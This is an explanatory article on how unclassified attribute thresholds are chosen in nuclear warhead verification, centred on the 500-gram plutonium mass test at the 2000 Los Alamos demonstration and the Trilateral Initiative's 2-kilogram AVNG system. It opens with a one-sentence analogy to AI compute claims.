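# Choosing unclassified attribute thresholds in nuclear warhead verification, and in claims about AI compute and capability

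## What a warhead inspection must prove and what it must hide

Nuclear warhead verification means checking that an object a country declares to be a nuclear warhead, or a component of one, matches the declaration. The host owns the item and has secrets to protect, while the inspector needs to be convinced that the declaration is true. The item usually stays in a sealed container that the inspector may not open, and the inspector may not see what the instruments beside it record. Instead, the inspector gets a yes or no answer to a question that both parties agreed on beforehand, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. A computer produces the answer by comparing the hidden measurement with that mass, which is called a threshold. Both parties know the threshold, so it cannot itself be a secret, and somebody has to choose it. Claims about AI can raise a similar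 problem when a developer needs to show that it trained a model with less than some amount of computing without revealing the details of the training.

### Why treaties counted missiles

Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited warhead delivery systems and used them to estimate the number of warheads. Perry and Zhukov (2025) trace this pattern in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. The SALT I agreement of 1972 relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections of missiles but had no provision for verifying the identity of the warheads on them. START I, in 1991, attributed warheads to missiles and bombers. Negotiators chose delivery systems because they are fairly easy to observe.

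New START, the last of the series, took effect in 2011. *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sets out its rules. Each side could deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers, carrying up to 1,550 warheads. On a missile, every re-entry vehicle (the casing that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere) counted as one warhead, and inspectors could count the casings. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, because air forces do not normally load bombers until they need them, so inspectors would have had no fixed number to check. Part of Russia's declared total of 1,549 for 2022 therefore came from this rule rather than from a count of actual warheads.

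The method does not work once a warhead is away from its missile. New START did not cover the thousands of warheads the two countries keep in storage, or shorter-range weapons, of which Russia may have up to 2,000. Warheads are much smaller than missiles and harder to track by satellite. Many Russian short-range launchers can also carry conventional weapons, so seeing a launcher is not enough to tell what it carries. A treaty that limited all warheads would probably have to let inspectors go to the containers and find out what is inside. Governments have so far been unwilling to allow this, which Perry and Zhukov attribute to what the political scientist Jane Vaynman calls the "transparency-security tradeoff".

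Inspectors no longer even count missiles. New START inspections stopped in 2020 with the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) summarises statements in which US officials have since called for a verifiable agreement that includes China and takes account of Russia's whole arsenal, including shorter-range weapons. It is hard to see how counting missiles could verify an agreement that broad.

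No such agreement is in sight. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals. One of the more ambitious ideas in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* is for the three countries to commit voluntarily to the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which would again leave stored warheads uncounted. The instruments are not ready either. GAO reported in 2023 that devices for measuring a weapon's radiation might need another five to ten years of development.

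### What is secret about a warhead

The pit, the fissile core of a weapon's first stage, matters most here. Its shape, the mass and isotopic proportions of its plutonium, and the materials around it are clues to the weapon's design. A rival could use them to judge how the weapon performs, and a country without nuclear weapons could use them to build one. Accordingly, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, gives national security and non-proliferation as two reasons for the secrecy around warheads.

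Each reason has a basis in law. M. William Johnson, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, wrote in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (2000) that quantitative information about weapons material tends to be "born classified", meaning that national law makes it secret from the moment it exists, without any official decision. It can stay secret even after the host has converted the material into a form that no longer fits a weapon. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises also promise not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state, in any way, to make or acquire nuclear weapons. That promise has little bearing on a Russian inspector in the United States, where the obstacle is national law, because the treaty recognises both countries as nuclear-weapon states. National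 law and the treaty both restrict what the host can show an inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state such as Norway.

Governments differ on what they keep secret. The United States publishes its definition of weapons-grade plutonium, while Russia, Johnson reports, treats its own as sensitive. The United States has also released a few facts about quantities. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, cite two of them: that 4 kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one explosive device, and that every US pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it.

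### What radiation reveals about plutonium

Plutonium is radioactive, and some of its radiation passes through the wall of a container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A germanium detector sorts the rays by energy and produces a spectrum, a graph with a peak at each of those energies. Peaks near 345, 645 and 658 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy) together show that plutonium is present. An analyst compares the peaks of plutonium-240 and plutonium-239 to get the isotopic ratio, the amount of plutonium-240 divided by the amount of plutonium-239. The ratio is low in weapons-grade plutonium, while Johnson puts it at about 0.25 in reactor-grade plutonium.

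A gamma-ray spectrum is a poor measure of plutonium mass because a thick piece of plutonium absorbs most of its own gamma rays. Neutrons escape more easily. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and a neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. An analyst can use those rates to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, then use the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 to calculate the mass of plutonium-239. In an invented example, the estimate is 60 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06. The item then holds 60 ÷ 0.06 = 1,000 grams of plutonium-239, and about 1,060 grams of plutonium in total, ignoring the minor isotopes.

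A surplus of single neutrons suggests that the plutonium is an oxide powder rather than metal, because alpha particles from plutonium knock single neutrons out of light elements such as oxygen. The surplus is not conclusive, since almost any light element touching the plutonium can have the same effect. Such difficulties grow when the inspector does not know how the item is built. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) surveys the available techniques in light of this problem.

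These instruments work well enough to reveal information the host must protect. Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos accepts in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object will produce classified results.

### Attributes and templates

Weapons laboratories have developed two ways of using such measurements without revealing them. In the attribute approach, the parties agree on properties that a genuine item should have, and the instrument shows only whether each one is present. Johnson likens this to calling something a duck because it looks, walks and quacks like one.

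How well an attribute check works depends on what other objects could pass it. Johnson's list for a plutonium weapon component has five properties: the plutonium should be weapons-grade, fairly large in amount, metallic, definite in shape, and old, meaning that it dates from before a US–Russian agreement that has kept newly produced plutonium out of weapons since the start of 1997. The output of a plant that takes pits apart is also weapons-grade, old and plentiful, and it may well be metal, so only its shape would distinguish it from an intact component.

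In the template approach, the instrument records a radiation signature, or template, of a reference item that both parties accept as genuine, and then compares later items with it. The parties don't have to agree on a list of attributes or on how much plutonium a warhead should contain. But the inspector needs some reason to believe that the reference item was a real warhead. One proposal is to pick it at random from the host's deployed missiles. The template also contains a lot of design information, so it must be kept secure and unaltered between visits.

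Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. Templates suit an inspection of many items of the same type, while attributes suit a mixed collection whose items share some features. An attribute system cannot identify a weapon's type, but it stores no secret signature, and the inspector can test it with unclassified plutonium. It also relies on thresholds far more openly than a template does.

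### From the detector to the light

Both approaches need an information barrier, the combination of hardware, software and procedures that hides the measured data and releases only the agreed answer. MacArthur describes one for attributes. In a test of mass, detectors pick up radiation from the container and send their signals to a computer inside a closed enclosure. The computer calculates the mass, which is secret, and a further step inside the enclosure compares it with the unclassified threshold. Only the outcome reaches the display outside, where a green light means the measurement is consistent with the declaration and a red light means it is not. The power supply and the operator's controls also connect to the enclosure, and a signal could leak along either, so anything that passes through the enclosure wall must go through its own data barrier.

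The host wants an enclosure that nothing can escape from, while the inspector worries that the host has wired the green light to stay on. MacArthur asks for a system that releases no classified information, allows the inspector to reach credible and independent conclusions, and runs reliably for its intended lifetime. He writes that engineers had thoroughly studied reliable systems that protect information and reliable systems that convince an inspector, but not systems meant to do both.

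His answer relies largely on simplicity. Both parties can study the entire design, which is not secret even though the data may be. Each module does one job and is no more complex than that job requires. Several simple layers of protection replace a single elaborate one, so that no single failure can release anything classified. The equipment has two modes. In the open mode, it measures unclassified plutonium with screens attached, and the inspector can watch the data at every stage. In the closed mode, it measures the real item, and the lights are the only working display.

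A demonstration in open mode is useful only if the machine behaves the same way once the screens are off. MacArthur says the inspector will be more confident if the computers demonstrably run independently of the mode. But this is hard to demonstrate. In a briefing on ways to verify warheads, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) rated both authentication and certification as extremely difficult. Authentication satisfies the inspector that the equipment works as claimed, and certification satisfies the host that it does not leak classified information.

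### Johnson's four tests

Before anyone builds a barrier, the parties have to decide what question it will answer. Johnson wrote his paper while Los Alamos was preparing to demonstrate an attribute system to Russian officials, and he proposed that a usable attribute should pass four tests:

- It is relevant. It helps to separate the items that an agreement covers from those it excludes, though the separation need not be perfect.
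- It is measurable, in a reasonable time and under realistic conditions, with a yes or no at the end.
- It is negotiable. If the mere existence of a property is classified, the host's diplomats can hardly discuss it with the other side.
- It is limited. The measurement takes in as little as possible beyond what the question needs, so that less can leak if something goes wrong.

The Los Alamos team dropped gallium as a possible attribute because the spectra of plutonium samples known to contain it showed no unambiguous sign of it. Gallium had looked relevant because weapon makers add it to plutonium metal for stability, and negotiable because that fact is public.

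Johnson adds that nearly everything he has said about choosing an attribute also applies to choosing its threshold. Even if the attribute is a good one, a badly chosen threshold makes the test a bad one.

His own example is the isotopic ratio, for which the demonstration used a threshold of 0.1. An item passed if it had less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. The threshold was relevant because it fell between weapons-grade and reactor-grade material, and negotiable because it did not refer to the weapons-grade definition that Russia regards as sensitive. To limit the measurement, the system used only the part of the spectrum between 630 and 670 keV. The peaks there are weak, so in the counting time available a result might be off by perhaps 10 percent. This error mattered little at 0.1, which is far from the ratios for both kinds of plutonium. With a threshold close to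 the weapons-grade value, the same error would sometimes have made a genuine item fail (a false rejection), and with one close to the reactor-grade value, it would sometimes have made the wrong item pass (a false acceptance).

A threshold for the isotopic ratio is easy to choose because the two materials have widely separated ratios, and a round number fits between them. Mass has no such gap, since anyone with enough plutonium can put any amount of it in a can. The amount in a real pit is also one of the things the host most wants to hide.

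An information barrier can hide the measured mass perfectly, but a green light will still reveal that the mass is above the threshold, because that is what the inspector came to find out. Suppose that a host's pits each contain 1,000 grams of plutonium (another invented figure) and that the host agrees to a threshold of 980. A green light then rules out every design that uses less than 980 grams, and an inspector who suspects that the host chose the threshold to fit its own pits can infer that they contain only slightly more. A threshold of 50 grams would reveal almost nothing about the design, but a can of plutonium scrap would also pass. Better shielding or simpler software cannot reduce what the result reveals. That depends on the attribute and threshold, which the parties choose before the inspector arrives.

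## The 500-gram threshold in the Los Alamos demonstration of 2000

In August 2000, at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration at Los Alamos, scientists from the US weapons laboratories measured a real pit while Russian officials watched. The equipment had to compare the mass of plutonium in the pit with a threshold that the Russians could know, and the Americans chose 500 grams. Johnson had written his paper on attributes and thresholds to prepare for the demonstration.

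The demonstration came about because the United States was helping to build a plutonium store at Mayak in Russia. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the store would hold up to 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that this plutonium came from dismantled weapons. The usual measurements would have revealed its mass and isotopic composition, both of which Russia classifies. The laboratories therefore built a system with an information barrier and tried it on an American pit first. The United States was the host and Russia the inspector at Los Alamos, and they would swap roles at Mayak.

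### What the Russian delegation saw

According to White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, the Americans wanted to show that a system could examine a classified component without revealing anything classified, and that an inspector could fully authenticate such a system. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the project, and the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest laboratories did the work. They combined two germanium detectors with a neutron multiplicity counter big enough to hold a 30-gallon drum. The system tested six attributes at once in about an hour.

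The operators first measured two unclassified samples in open mode. One was a lopsided dumbbell that the team had assembled from five metal plates, made many years earlier as fuel for a research reactor. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide powder. For most of the attributes, one sample could turn the light green and the other could turn it red. The plates, at about 25 grams each, were too light and too asymmetric and contained too much plutonium-240, but they were not oxide. The powder contained about 1.3 kilograms of plutonium with a low isotopic ratio, but it was oxide.

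Los Alamos also had some recently purified oxide that would have failed the age test. Johnson's *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration* explains that the team left it out because there was time for only two measurements in open mode. So the visitors probably never saw the age light turn red.

Next, the operators switched to closed mode and measured the pit, which passed all six tests. The Russians then chose the oxide from the two earlier samples, and the operators measured it again in closed mode to show that the lights gave consistent results. The operators also showed that the system shut itself down if anyone tried to breach the barrier. Afterwards, the visitors could examine the equipment and question its builders.

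The repeat measurement was a modest check on the problem MacArthur had raised, whether a machine behaves the same way once its screens are off. It covered only one sample, which the machine had already measured, and a dishonest host could still have built a machine that treated the pit differently. The visit came closer to achieving the first aim than the second. White reports that the United States certified the system for use at its own facility, but says of the documentation only that the team prepared it as if Russia were going to authenticate the system.

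*Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*, from Livermore, dates the demonstration to August 2001, which is almost certainly a mistake. White gives 14–17 August 2000 for the whole event, and the conference paper on the demonstration gives 16 August 2000 as the day the Russians watched it. Kouzes and Geelhood (2002), in *Composite Signatures of Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Technologies*, also give August 2000. MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues (2001), in *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, were already recommending spare parts on the basis of "the US demonstration" in June 2001, two months before the Livermore date.

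### Six thresholds

Two of the tests look for peaks in a gamma-ray spectrum. Their thresholds are in sigma, the typical size of the random fluctuations in a count. A five-sigma peak rises above the background by five times that amount.

| Attribute | The light is green if |
|---|---|
| Plutonium present | characteristic gamma-ray peaks appear at the five-sigma level |
| Isotopic ratio | there is less than 0.1 as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
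| Mass | there are more than 500 grams of plutonium |
| No oxide | the neutron excess is no more than 0.5, or no 871-keV peak appears at the three-sigma level |
| Symmetry | each of eight banks of neutron detectors reads within 15 percent of their average |
| Age | the last chemical separation of the plutonium from americium was before 1 January 1997 |

Johnson told the visitors that the thresholds were unclassified and consistent with earlier discussions between the two governments, and that the team had chosen them for this demonstration only.

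The threshold for the presence of plutonium was the easiest to set. Johnson calls it an obvious tautology that a plutonium component should contain plutonium, so the team needed only a statistical rule for deciding whether the peaks were real. A random fluctuation reaches five sigma about once in 3.5 million tries. The rule does not depend on weapon design and reveals nothing about it, but it excludes very little, since the fuel plates contain plutonium too.

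### A ratio that avoids the word "weapons-grade"

White's review shows that the Americans had used the isotopic threshold of 0.1 before the demonstration, in a prototype at a June 1999 workshop for the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to place surplus weapons material under inspection. US secrecy rules would have allowed the team to refer to the American definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Johnson feared that any mention of Russia's definition would make Russia less likely to accept the system or a later version.

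A green light for the ratio therefore shows only that the plutonium falls on the weapons side of a threshold that both governments could discuss, not that the item meets either country's definition. The ratio is evidence of where the plutonium came from, and the threshold is not a physical limit on what can explode. Reactor-grade plutonium can also be used in weapons, a fact the US government declassified in 1967.

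Johnson's claim that an error of 10 percent would do little harm depends on what is in the container. About 6 percent of the plutonium in the oxide sample was plutonium-240. If nearly all the rest was plutonium-239, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was about 0.064, and the system would have had to overestimate it by more than half to reach the threshold of 0.1. Reactor-grade plutonium has a ratio of about 0.25, which the system would have had to underestimate by 60 percent. Errors that large are very unlikely.

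The fuel plates' ratio was closer to the threshold. They contained about 12 percent plutonium-240, a ratio of roughly 0.136, so a reading 27 percent too low would let them pass. Johnson expected this to happen about 2 percent of the time because of counting statistics alone. If a host can ask for another measurement whenever the light is red, the chance rises to nearly 6 percent over three independent attempts. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) had listed a procedure for repeating measurements among the system's requirements. The number of attempts allowed affects the error rate as much as the threshold does.

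### Where 500 grams came from

For the mass threshold, the team used the published fact that every US pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists this release as entry 99-4, the fourth action of 1999, and the entry ends with the words "no elaboration".

This made 500 grams an unusually safe threshold for the host. Anyone who knew the statement and accepted that the object was an American plutonium pit could have predicted the green light, and so would have learned nothing new about the design from it. The government had already made the disclosure in 1999, when it decided to release one fact about all its plutonium pits. Classification officials could weigh that decision in advance, without considering what each inspection might reveal about the particular pit in the container.

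The threshold also protected the host against false rejection. If the statement is true, a genuine US pit can fail the mass test only through measurement error. But if some type of pit contains only a little more than 500 grams, a red light from an item that both sides believed to be genuine would suggest that its mass was near the minimum. Repeated measurements could strengthen that inference. A low threshold makes this unlikely for most designs, but the public statement does not rule it out.

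"No elaboration" means that officials may not say how far above 500 grams any pit is. According to the same list, the average mass in US weapons and the mass in any particular type remain classified. The list gives 4 kilograms as hypothetically enough for one explosive device, and about 6 kilograms each for the Trinity test device and the Nagasaki bomb. The threshold is an eighth of the first amount and a twelfth of the second. These comparisons suggest that 500 grams is a loose lower limit, though they don't give the mass of a modern pit.

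#### Why the government released the figure

The entry gives no reason for the release, and the department notes that most of the documents behind its list remain classified. The timing suggests that the release was related to verification. In December 1997, American, Russian and IAEA experts met to discuss how to inspect plutonium from weapons. They outlined a table that refers to containers with more than "X grams" of plutonium. *Instrument Recommendations for Trilateral Initiative Attribute Verification Measurement Technologies* (Nicholas, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) reproduces the table. In March 1998, at Obninsk in Russia, the experts agreed to develop a test for a still-unspecified threshold mass.

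Entry 99-4 followed in 1999. By October of that year, Whiteson and MacArthur were describing a system that would compare a pit's mass with an "agreed-upon unclassified" threshold. The designers of such a system would need a statement that every pit contains at least a certain amount, and the statement has little obvious use to anyone else. The entry also came when, by the department's own account, declassification had slowed considerably. The government most likely released the figure to serve as a threshold, but this is an inference from dates and wording, and the release may have had another purpose.

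A later decision about uranium supports the inference. In *Declassification Determination*, Eckroade, an Energy Department official, allowed researchers on warhead verification to use a detection threshold of 500 grams of uranium-235. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* dates the decision to 21 October 2013. In this case, Eckroade explicitly gives verification as the purpose.

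The uranium decision also reveals less. Entry 99-4 is a statement about real pits, while Eckroade's decision only permits researchers to use a number. According to a note, measurements of actual components remain classified. Nobody can conclude from the decision that every American uranium component contains 500 grams of uranium-235. But the government also loses the protection that the plutonium statement provides, because if a threshold does not rest on a published fact about the items, an inspector may learn something new about them from a green or red light.

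### Testing for metal by looking for oxide

The plutonium in a pit is metal, but Johnson writes that no radiation measurement can directly prove that plutonium of unknown shape is metallic. The team decided to look for signs of oxide instead and to make "absence of oxide" the attribute.

Detecting the gallium in a pit's plutonium would have provided more positive evidence, but the team could not do it. They had hoped that alpha particles or neutrons from the plutonium would make the gallium emit recognisable gamma rays, for example by turning some of it into radioactive gallium-70 or gallium-72. Without that signal, they had to rely on the absence of another material.

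The oxide test used two measurements. The team used a neutron counter to estimate alpha, the number of neutrons that alpha particles knock out of light elements for every neutron from spontaneous fission. Theory predicts the value of alpha for pure oxide, but impurities, moisture and the size of the oxide particles change it in real oxide. The team therefore measured samples of oxide and metal and chose a threshold of 0.5 from the results. They also looked for a gamma-ray peak at 871 keV, which physicists had long taken as a sign of oxygen.

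Five months before the demonstration, a Pacific Northwest study had cast doubt on that peak as evidence of oxide. In *Origin of The 871-keV Gamma Ray and the "Oxide" Attribute*, Peurrung, Arthur and colleagues (2000) measured about 5 grams of weapons-grade oxide powder in air, argon and nitrogen, before and after removing impurities. With the purified powder, the 871-keV peak appeared in nitrogen but not in argon, and the two spectra were otherwise almost identical. The group also dissolved plutonium and americium in acids. The peak appeared in nitric acid, which contains nitrogen, and grew in proportion to the acid's concentration. Americium in hydrochloric acid produced no measurable peak.

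Peurrung and colleagues concluded that the gamma-ray peak comes from alpha particles striking nitrogen, usually in the air in and around the powder. Solid metal has much less surface in contact with air, so it does not produce the peak. The peak therefore shows that the plutonium is not metal, but its absence does not rule out oxide, because a host can suppress the peak by compacting the powder, purifying it or sealing it in argon. They proposed renaming the attribute "presence of nitrogen". Johnson, writing a few months later, more cautiously treated nitrogen as one source of the gamma ray alongside oxygen.

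The way the team combined the measurements made this weakness more serious. A red light required both an alpha above 0.5 and a peak at 871 keV. The team wanted both because a neutron test alone could reject items that contained no oxide. It would have rejected the fuel plates, which are made of a plutonium-aluminium alloy that gives off extra neutrons. It might also have rejected some real pits. According to the Energy Department's list, some pits or weapons have beryllium bonded to plutonium, and beryllium readily gives off neutrons when alpha particles strike it.

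But if both signs are necessary for a red light, a host can hide oxide by removing one of them. Powder in argon would pass no matter how many extra neutrons it emitted. Turning the light red for either sign would catch this powder, but it would also reject the plates and perhaps some genuine pits. Adjusting the threshold for alpha would not help much either, because inspectors cannot tell from the neutrons which light element they come from. An electromagnetic coil might help, because its electrical response can distinguish metal from oxide. Kouzes and Geelhood list it among several techniques that could supplement radiation detectors.

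The sources differ on how strong the 871-keV peak had to be. Johnson's paper of July 2000 gives five sigma, while his slides for the demonstration give three. Three is the better figure for the system the Russians saw, since the paper describes a system still in preparation. The team may have lowered the requirement in between, or the paper may be wrong. A three-sigma threshold allows a weaker peak to count as evidence of oxide, but random fluctuations then produce a false peak more often, about once in 740 measurements. A false peak matters only if alpha is also above 0.5. Oxide sealed in argon would pass at either threshold.

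### Shape and age

Johnson's original list of attributes called for plutonium in a "definite configuration", as opposed to scrap or loose powder. The system used a narrower test, with eight banks of neutron detectors around the container. The light was green if no bank's reading differed from the average of all eight by more than 15 percent.

This tests whether the plutonium looks roughly the same all the way around the container. A sphere would pass, and so would an upright cylinder or a ring. The host does not have to say which of these shapes its pits have. That is useful because the United States has acknowledged only that some weapons contain non-spherical parts, without identifying the parts or the weapons. But many objects that are not weapon components would also pass. Johnson notes that even the oxide powder normally looked symmetrical, although it could shift in its can. He does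 not explain why the limit was 15 percent. A tighter limit would have rejected more irregular objects, but it might also have rejected a pit that sat slightly off centre.

The age threshold came from the US–Russian agreement on newly produced plutonium. No instrument can read a production date directly, but an analyst can estimate how long ago the plutonium was last purified by comparing the amounts of plutonium-241 and americium-241. Plutonium-241 gradually decays into americium-241, which chemical purification removes and which then starts to build up again.

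That date can be much later than the date of production. For example, the plutonium in the recently purified oxide at Los Alamos was made before the last American production reactor closed, but the laboratory separated it from its americium in 1999, so it would have failed. Plutonium made for weapons before 1997 would also fail if the host had purified it afterwards. An agreement could allow for this, but the host might then have to disclose when it had processed its material.

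A fixed calendar date also means that the required age keeps increasing. Plutonium had to be at least about three years and seven months old in August 2000, and would have had to be at least about 13 years and seven months old in August 2010. The system therefore needs the current date from a clock that both sides trust. White describes a later American system that replaced the battery-powered clock with two weak gamma-ray sources, one long-lived and one short-lived. The short-lived source fades faster, so the ratio between the two shows how much time has passed.

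### What could pass all six tests

In his example of the plant that takes pits apart, Johnson argued that only shape would distinguish some of the output from an intact component, but symmetry was the only aspect of shape the system checked. If the plant melted a pit and cast the metal as a short cylinder, the cylinder would contain weapons-grade plutonium, weigh more than 500 grams, and be symmetrical and free of oxide. Unless the plant had also purified the plutonium chemically, it would be old enough too, and all six lights would be green although the cylinder was not an intact component.

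Oxide from the same plant might also pass, but only if it were evenly packed and sealed in argon, and its plutonium were old enough. The oxide sample that the Russians saw had plenty of plutonium with a low isotope ratio and usually measured as symmetrical, so it was mainly the oxide light that distinguished it from a pit.

The low mass threshold allows another kind of cheating. A host with 4 kilograms of old weapons-grade plutonium could cast seven cylinders of about 570 grams each and declare each one a pit, and every cylinder could pass. If an agreement gave credit for each pit handed over, the host would receive seven credits for plutonium that is hypothetically enough for one bomb. A threshold of 3 kilograms would stop this, but the host could accept it only if all its pits contained more than that and it was willing to disclose this. Inspectors could not catch the cheating by adding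 up the plutonium in all the containers, because the lights do not show them the masses.

How much these gaps matter depends on the agreement. Congress wanted to know that the plutonium at Mayak came from weapons, which is still true of plutonium from a pit that a plant has melted down. Johnson noted that the plant was only an illustration and had no bearing on what the Mayak store required. An agreement to count intact pits before their destruction would need a better test of shape, or a way to track each pit from the warhead to the container.

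The plan for the Mayak system dropped the tests of symmetry and age. In June 2001, MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues specified only four attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, its mass and whether it was metal. Without a shape test, the system could not have distinguished a pit from a lump of the same metal, though it may not have needed to do so for a store of weapons plutonium.

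The 500-gram threshold would also have worked differently at Mayak, because entry 99-4 covers only American pits. If a Russian pit passed the same test, the United States would learn that it contained more than 500 grams, which might be new information. A failure would reveal something more surprising. Russia would have to decide what minimum it was willing to disclose, which need not be 500 grams. The test system that later came out of the Trilateral Initiative used 2 kilograms.

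## The Trilateral Initiative and its 2-kilogram test system

The United States and Russia used the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, to explore whether the IAEA could inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons while its form was still secret. An IAEA press release (2001) describes the aim as a new verification system for material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes. The IAEA differed from the inspector at Los Alamos because many of its member states have no nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, as well as national law, therefore limited what the hosts could reveal.

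VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) summarises a Vienna seminar at which Thomas Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative, and Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, explained the plan. Inspectors would check the attributes of each item, then seal and monitor it. Later the host would take the item to a conversion plant, where inspectors would check it again before the host converted it to an unclassified form out of their sight. The inspectors would then measure the product. Lawyers drafted a new model agreement for the Initiative because both countries' existing agreements with the IAEA let them withdraw material whenever they chose, whereas a decision to submit material under the Initiative was meant to be irreversible.

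By the IAEA's 2002 General Conference, new governments in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the Initiative. They called it a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place. Calling it a success was an overstatement, because the experts had not fixed the mass threshold by late 2001, nobody had built the instrument for Russia, and Shea still counted authentication among the unresolved problems. The talks more likely failed to begin for political reasons than for these technical ones, since the American and Russian laboratories went on building the instrument for another seven years.

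Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for inspections. The prospects for this have since worsened. Russia has formally withdrawn from a separate agreement with the United States on disposing of weapons plutonium, according to The Moscow Times' *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money* (2025).

### A mass threshold for each store

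Technical experts from the three parties agreed on only three attributes, half as many as the Los Alamos system tested. An item had to contain plutonium, have an isotopic ratio below 0.1 (the threshold used at Los Alamos), and contain more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, wrote that the mass threshold "has yet to be defined and will most likely be inventory specific". The inventory is the set of items inspectors have to check, such as the contents of one store.

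A mass threshold has to be below the mass of the lightest genuine item, with some margin for measurement error, but above the mass of whatever the inspector wants to exclude. Both limits depend on what is in the store. Suppose one store holds items of 3 to 4 kilograms each, while another also holds some of 1.5 kilograms. A threshold of 2 kilograms works well at the first store, where every genuine item passes easily and a green light reveals only a loose lower limit on its mass. At the second store, the lighter items would get a red light, which would reveal that they contain less than 2 kilograms.

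The host could avoid the red lights by asking for a threshold of 1 kilogram at the second store. But an inspector who knew both thresholds might guess that some items there contained between 1 and 2 kilograms. A host can therefore give away information during the negotiations, before any measurements. Using one low threshold everywhere avoids this, but makes the test weaker at stores that hold only heavy items.

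The 500 grams used at Los Alamos was a threshold of this sort, low enough for every American plutonium pit.

### From neutrons to kilograms

The experts specified an instrument called the AVNG, whose name refers to attribute verification, neutrons and gamma rays. Engineers at VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it under a contract with Los Alamos. In *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues describe a germanium detector beside a large neutron counter, in which 164 helium-3 tubes surround a cavity big enough for a sealed container. A shielded enclosure holds everything except the operator's panel.

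Gamma rays alone would have been of little use for a threshold of 2 kilograms. Göttsche and Kirchner cite an American system that estimated a minimum mass from gamma rays, assuming that the plutonium absorbed none of them. It estimated 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239. The AVNG therefore used neutrons to estimate the mass, as the Los Alamos system had.

Not all the neutrons counted come from the spontaneous fission of plutonium-240, so their number cannot be converted directly into a mass. Light elements add single neutrons, as in the oxide test at Los Alamos. Some neutrons also split other nuclei, mainly plutonium-239, which release more neutrons. This process, called multiplication, makes the bursts of neutrons larger, so it raises the rate of triples more than the rate of pairs. An analyst who knows what share of neutrons the counter detects can work out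 how much each process contributes from the measured rates of singles, pairs and triples. The analyst can measure that share without a weapon component by using a source of californium-252, which also splits spontaneously.

The remaining steps are arithmetic. According to Göttsche and Kirchner, a gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,020 neutrons a second through spontaneous fission, at an average of 2.16 per fission. That is about 472 fissions a second. If F is the number of spontaneous fissions per second in the item and R is its isotopic ratio, then:

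mass of plutonium-240 in grams = F ÷ 472

total mass in grams = (F ÷ 472) × (1 + 1/R)

The second formula counts only plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. A careful analyst would also allow for plutonium-238 and plutonium-242, which split spontaneously too.

For example, an item with about 66,000 spontaneous fissions a second contains 140 grams of plutonium-240. If the ratio is 0.07, it also contains 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, so the total of 2,140 grams is above the threshold. A gamma-ray measurement that is 10 percent too high would hardly matter to the ratio test, but it would give a ratio of 0.077 and lower the calculated total to about 1,960 grams. The mass light would then turn red even if the neutron measurement were perfect.

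### How an unknown shape biases the estimate

The neutron equations treat the item as a single point. They assume all neutrons have the same energy, and that each has the same chance of causing another fission and of reaching a detector, wherever in the item it started. These assumptions fail in a thick piece of metal. A neutron released at the centre of a ball crosses more plutonium than one near the surface, so it is more likely to split another nucleus on the way out.

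The neutrons from the centre therefore contribute more than their share of the large bursts. Because of those bursts, the equations overestimate multiplication across the item as a whole and attribute too little of the count to spontaneous fission, so the estimated mass is usually too low. Analysts can correct for this if they know the shape, but the host keeps the shape secret. Göttsche and Kirchner note that the proposed corrections still depend on how the item is built and call for more research into the size of the effect.

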